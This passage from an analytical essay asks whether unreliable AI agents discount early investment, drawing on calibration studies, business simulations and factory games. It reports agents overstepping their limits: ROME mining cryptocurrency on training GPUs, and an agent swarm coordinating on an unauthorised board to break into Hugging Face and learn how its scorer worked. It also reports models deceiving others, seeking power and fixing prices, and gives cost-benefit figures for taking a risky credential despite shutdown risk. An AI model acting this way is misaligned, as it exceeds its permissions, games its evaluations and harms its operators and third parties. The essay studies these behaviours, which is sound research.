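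The best evidence that agents are getting better at judging their own success is in Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models five times per task on general assistant tasks and customer-service tasks. Recent models, particularly Claude models, gave confidence ratings much closer to their real success rates than earlier models did. However, models got better at telling their successes from their failures only on the customer-service tasks, and some of the newest models were worse at it on the assistant tasks.

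Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after finishing, when they could look at their own work. An agent deciding how to spend its first hour can't do that. Ratings after the fact don't always help either. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' test gave finished work a 61% to 77% chance of being right when the real rates were 22% to 35%. Some of the disagreement may come from the tasks. A model that always reports 80% confidence looks well calibrated on tasks it usually solves and badly calibrated on tasks it usually fails. Grading errors also matter, because an agent that solves a task and gets marked wrong looks overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the 26 customer-service tasks without grading errors, calibration improved more than anything else they measured.

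They also found that agents' results were still inconsistent. They score each task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed, so a task the agent solves in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Scores stayed low even for the latest models. If chance plays that large a part in whether a run succeeds, real agents still have a reason to discount early instrumental investment.

### How overconfidence changes the decision

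The next table applies the forecasts from a quarter of the way through Kaddour and colleagues' tasks to the eight-hour example, in which an agent with running reward spends an hour on compute that raises its later output. It assumes a constant hazard and treats each percentage as the chance of finishing all eight hours. (The calculations are original. The real tasks took at most about 15 minutes of computer time, so the table shows only what errors of this size would do.)

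| Model | Gain needed, given its real success rate | Gain needed, given its forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 23% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 19% |
| A flawless agent | 14% | 14% |

If it acted on its own forecast, Gemini 3 Pro would behave almost like a flawless agent. It would accept compute that raised its output by 20%, but accepting it would reduce its expected output by about 6.5%. So an unreliable agent that plans from its own forecasts may already invest early. Making it more reliable would make those investments profitable, but would change its behaviour much less than the original argument predicts.

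Overconfidence discourages other investments. An agent with Gemini 3 Pro's real success rate has a half-life of 3.7 hours, short enough that writing the tests from the earlier example is worthwhile. If it forecast an 87% chance of success, it would think its half-life was about 40 hours and skip the tests. It would also see less reason to take a risky credential when reward comes only at the end. If the credential halves the work, the agent should accept up to a 43% chance of shutdown, but an agent that expects to finish anyway would accept only 5%.

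A forecast can also be wrong about which tasks the agent can do. An agent has the strongest reason to take a risk for extra resources when it knows it would otherwise fail, but agents often don't know. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, a task the agent solved had a higher forecast than a task it failed only 53% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) gave agents tasks for which they lacked a necessary tool. The agents often carried on anyway, using two to five times as many tokens as when they stopped early.

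This could change quickly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent's confidence on the results of its own runs. GRPO already produces several scored attempts at each task, so the method needs no extra runs. It turned a weak agent's confidence into a useful early signal of success. Training like this would make a weak agent discount early investment more, without making it any more reliable.

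Even a good forecast may not affect behaviour. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that agents in small worlds described in text often had the relevant information about their situation and the value of their options but didn't act on it. Barkan and colleagues' models acted on their forecasts much more consistently, perhaps because each decision was a single yes or no. Okcu and colleagues' result is probably more relevant to early investment, which is usually one choice among dozens in a long run and which nobody asks the agent to justify.

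### Simulated businesses

Forecasts can't show whether an agent will give something up early for a later return. Simulated businesses test this more directly because nearly every useful action in a business costs money before it earns any.

In the original version of *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine that costs $2 a day. It can research products, find suppliers, order stock and set prices. Each of nine models had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218, against $844 for the one person who tried, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. That run went wrong early, when the agent thought an order had arrived before it had. It eventually declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee was still charged. Every model had runs that derailed, with no clear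 connection to the agent's memory filling up.

Stock pays for itself quickly, so the discount on it should be small for all but the weakest agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went 102 days on average before its sales stopped for good, and Claude 3.5 Haiku went eight. If the chance of sales stopping is the same each day, an order that takes ten days to pay for itself would fail to do so about 9% of the time for Sonnet and 71% of the time for Haiku. Haiku could reasonably have ordered very little. But its sales most likely stopped because it managed the machine badly, and the results don't show whether it ever held back an order because it thought it might fail.

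Scoring also matters, because Vending-Bench counted unsold stock at its purchase price, so an agent lost nothing by buying too much. In its most profitable run, Sonnet built up more and more stock. Backlund and Petersson saw this as partly a mistake, because the agent was ordering new products when it should have refilled the machine from its own storeroom, so the growing stock may not be a sign of bold investment. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the later version, which lasts a simulated year, adds dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries, and counts only the money the agent has at the end, so unsold stock is now a loss. The designers estimate that a good human strategy would make about $63,000. In a version where models compete, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the best average, from Claude Opus 5, was $11,182.

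*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) offers a much wider range of investments. The agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It can pay for advertising, product development, research projects, server capacity, customer support and market research that reveals new groups of customers. Costs come immediately, while the revenue may take weeks. The score is the cash left at the end. If cash falls below zero, the run ends in bankruptcy and scores nothing, even if the company did well for the first 400 days.

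| Agent | Bankruptcies in 3 runs | Average days survived | Cash at the end of the best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 462 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 294 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 378 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | 500 | $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 500 | $75,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 500 | $44,000 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 36 | 0 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | – | 500 | $15.8 million |

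Across all 16 models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. The three models that never went bankrupt lost most of their starting money even in their best runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol made more than $11 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two.

These results don't show that more reliable models invest earlier or more. In their best runs, GPT-5.6 Sol added customers fastest and then gradually let them all go, Claude Opus 4.8 tried many things early and became passive once it had some cash, and Claude Opus 4.7 cut its spending much earlier and concentrated on protecting its money. Opus 4.7 looks the most like an agent that discounts the future. But with three runs per model and descriptions of only the best one, we can't tell whether a poor record leads to caution. Early spending also brings bankruptcy closer here, so the risk of failure depends partly on the investment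 itself, which a fixed discount can't represent.

The program with fixed rules shows that profitable investments existed. It kept prices constant and spent its advertising and development money on a few groups of customers. Chen and colleagues tuned it by trying many settings, an advantage the models didn't have. When they shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested still finished with less money than it started with. An agent that was only reluctant to wait for slow returns should have done better in the short version by spending less, unless the company's fixed costs were high. Losing money in both versions suggests that the models were bad at choosing what to spend it on.

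Runs collapse or diverge in other simulations too. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), where agents manage a company's finances, 16% of runs survived to the end, and five of the 11 models had no surviving runs. *Business Arena* (2026) ran each of 15 models ten times in the same simulated market, starting with $80,000, because early decisions change the capital and opportunities available later and small differences between runs can grow. *AutoVend* (2026) lists similar simulations of online shops and a supermarket. All of these simulations are limited as evidence on this question because the weaker models are both less likely to survive and worse at business.

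### Bad at investing or unwilling to invest

A game with no risk of ending early can separate the two. In *SidConArena*, Feng, Chen and He (2026) had models play a trading board game in which players bid for colonies and technologies that produce resources on later turns. The game lasts a fixed number of turns and only the final holdings count, so a player has no reason to discount. Good play means investing early and turning the proceeds into points late. The models often failed to buy productive assets early. Each turn looked sensible because the model saved resources and kept its stocks balanced, but the model ended the game with little capacity to score.

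But the agents also traded too much for ships, which they use to bid on the productive assets. In one trade, GPT-4o mini gave three units of industry for a ship worth one. Feng and colleagues call the problem a failure of long-term planning. Their evidence is a reading of selected games, and the models they used are fairly old, with GPT-5 among the strongest. Still, the games show that an agent can underinvest when unreliability gives it no reason to, so low early investment isn't enough evidence of an implicit discount.

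The need to invest is even clearer in factory games. In the *Factorio Learning Environment* (2025), an agent builds mines and machines that keep producing without it. Some tasks need at most two machines and others nearly 100, and in open play the agent is told to build the largest factory possible. *Factoriax* (2026), a faster simulator of the same kind, has a task that requires 100 hulls and 100 engine units within 2,000 moves. Making the parts by hand is too slow, so the agent must build a production line. If reward comes only at the end, refusing to invest in this task is a mistake at every level of reliability, so failure shows a lack of skill. Open play would be a better place to look for a discount for unreliability, because reward accumulates with production and building machines comes at the expense of immediate output.

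Unwillingness can also come from an agent's values. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by the benchmark's developer Andon Labs, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors. Earlier Claude models had deceived others and sought power to make more money. Andon Labs found neither behavior in Opus 4.8, though it still joined some price-fixing cartels. It isn't clear that better conduct caused the lower earnings. But if a newer, more capable model passes up a profitable action, we shouldn't assume that it expected to fail before the profit came.

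### Two cases of unrequested acquisition

Agents have sometimes obtained resources that nobody asked them to get. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes one case involving ROME, a model that Alibaba researchers trained to carry out long tasks with tools. A company firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions behind them. The developers also found that it had used some of the graphics processors assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency, which slowed the training and made it more expensive.

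The processors were already within the agent's reach, so using them probably took few steps, and mining starts to pay almost immediately. Money in an outside account could also outlast the run that earned it, so the discount is small. What the agent gained is less clear, because mined currency wouldn't normally raise the score on a training task. If it didn't, the mining was acquisitive in the ordinary sense but not an instrumental investment in the task, and the risk of failing later was irrelevant. The behaviour might have come from some accident of training instead.

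The other case is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between July 11 and 13, 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, a swarm of its own agents likely carried it out. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board during a test of hacking ability in which they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

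This looks much more like an instrumental investment, since knowledge of the scorer is useful only when the agent's work is scored. It also took some effort. There were nearly 60 messages and files per agent, although some may have had nothing to do with the attack. The benefit would have come only at the end of a run. According to the original argument, unreliability should discourage an agent most under these conditions.

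However, the agents were sharing what they found, so if one agent posted something useful and then failed, the others could still use it. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of finding something useful, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 99.9%. Even at 0.1% each, it would be about 50%. An investment can be worthwhile for a group like this even though no single member is reliable, as long as the members care about the group's success or expect to benefit from what the others find. An agent that cared only about its own score would have less reason to do the work itself and more reason to wait for others' results.

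Both cases show that agents can acquire things without permission, but not how the risk of failure affected them. Nobody compared less and more reliable versions of the same agent in the same situation. We would also need to know how many agents had the same opportunity and didn't take it. At Hugging Face, about 500 of the 1,200 didn't join, but some may have had nothing to contribute.

### Cheap acquisitions barely depend on reliability

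In the ROME case, the most important factor is the number of steps an acquisition takes. Suppose a task has 300 steps, each producing the same amount of output that the agent keeps, and the agent can spend its first few steps acquiring a resource that raises output in the remaining steps. The table gives the gain in output needed to make this worthwhile.

| Reliability per step | Gain needed if the resource takes 3 steps | Gain needed if it takes 60 steps |
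|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.2% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 1.2% | 29% |
| 100% | 1.0% | 25% |

Raising an agent's reliability from 99% to 99.9% per step would make a 60-step investment that raises output by half worthwhile. A three-step investment with the same benefit was already well worth making. So if an upgraded agent starts taking resources that were always a few steps away, the reason is more likely that it now knows how to get them, or that its training rewarded something similar, than that it is more reliable.
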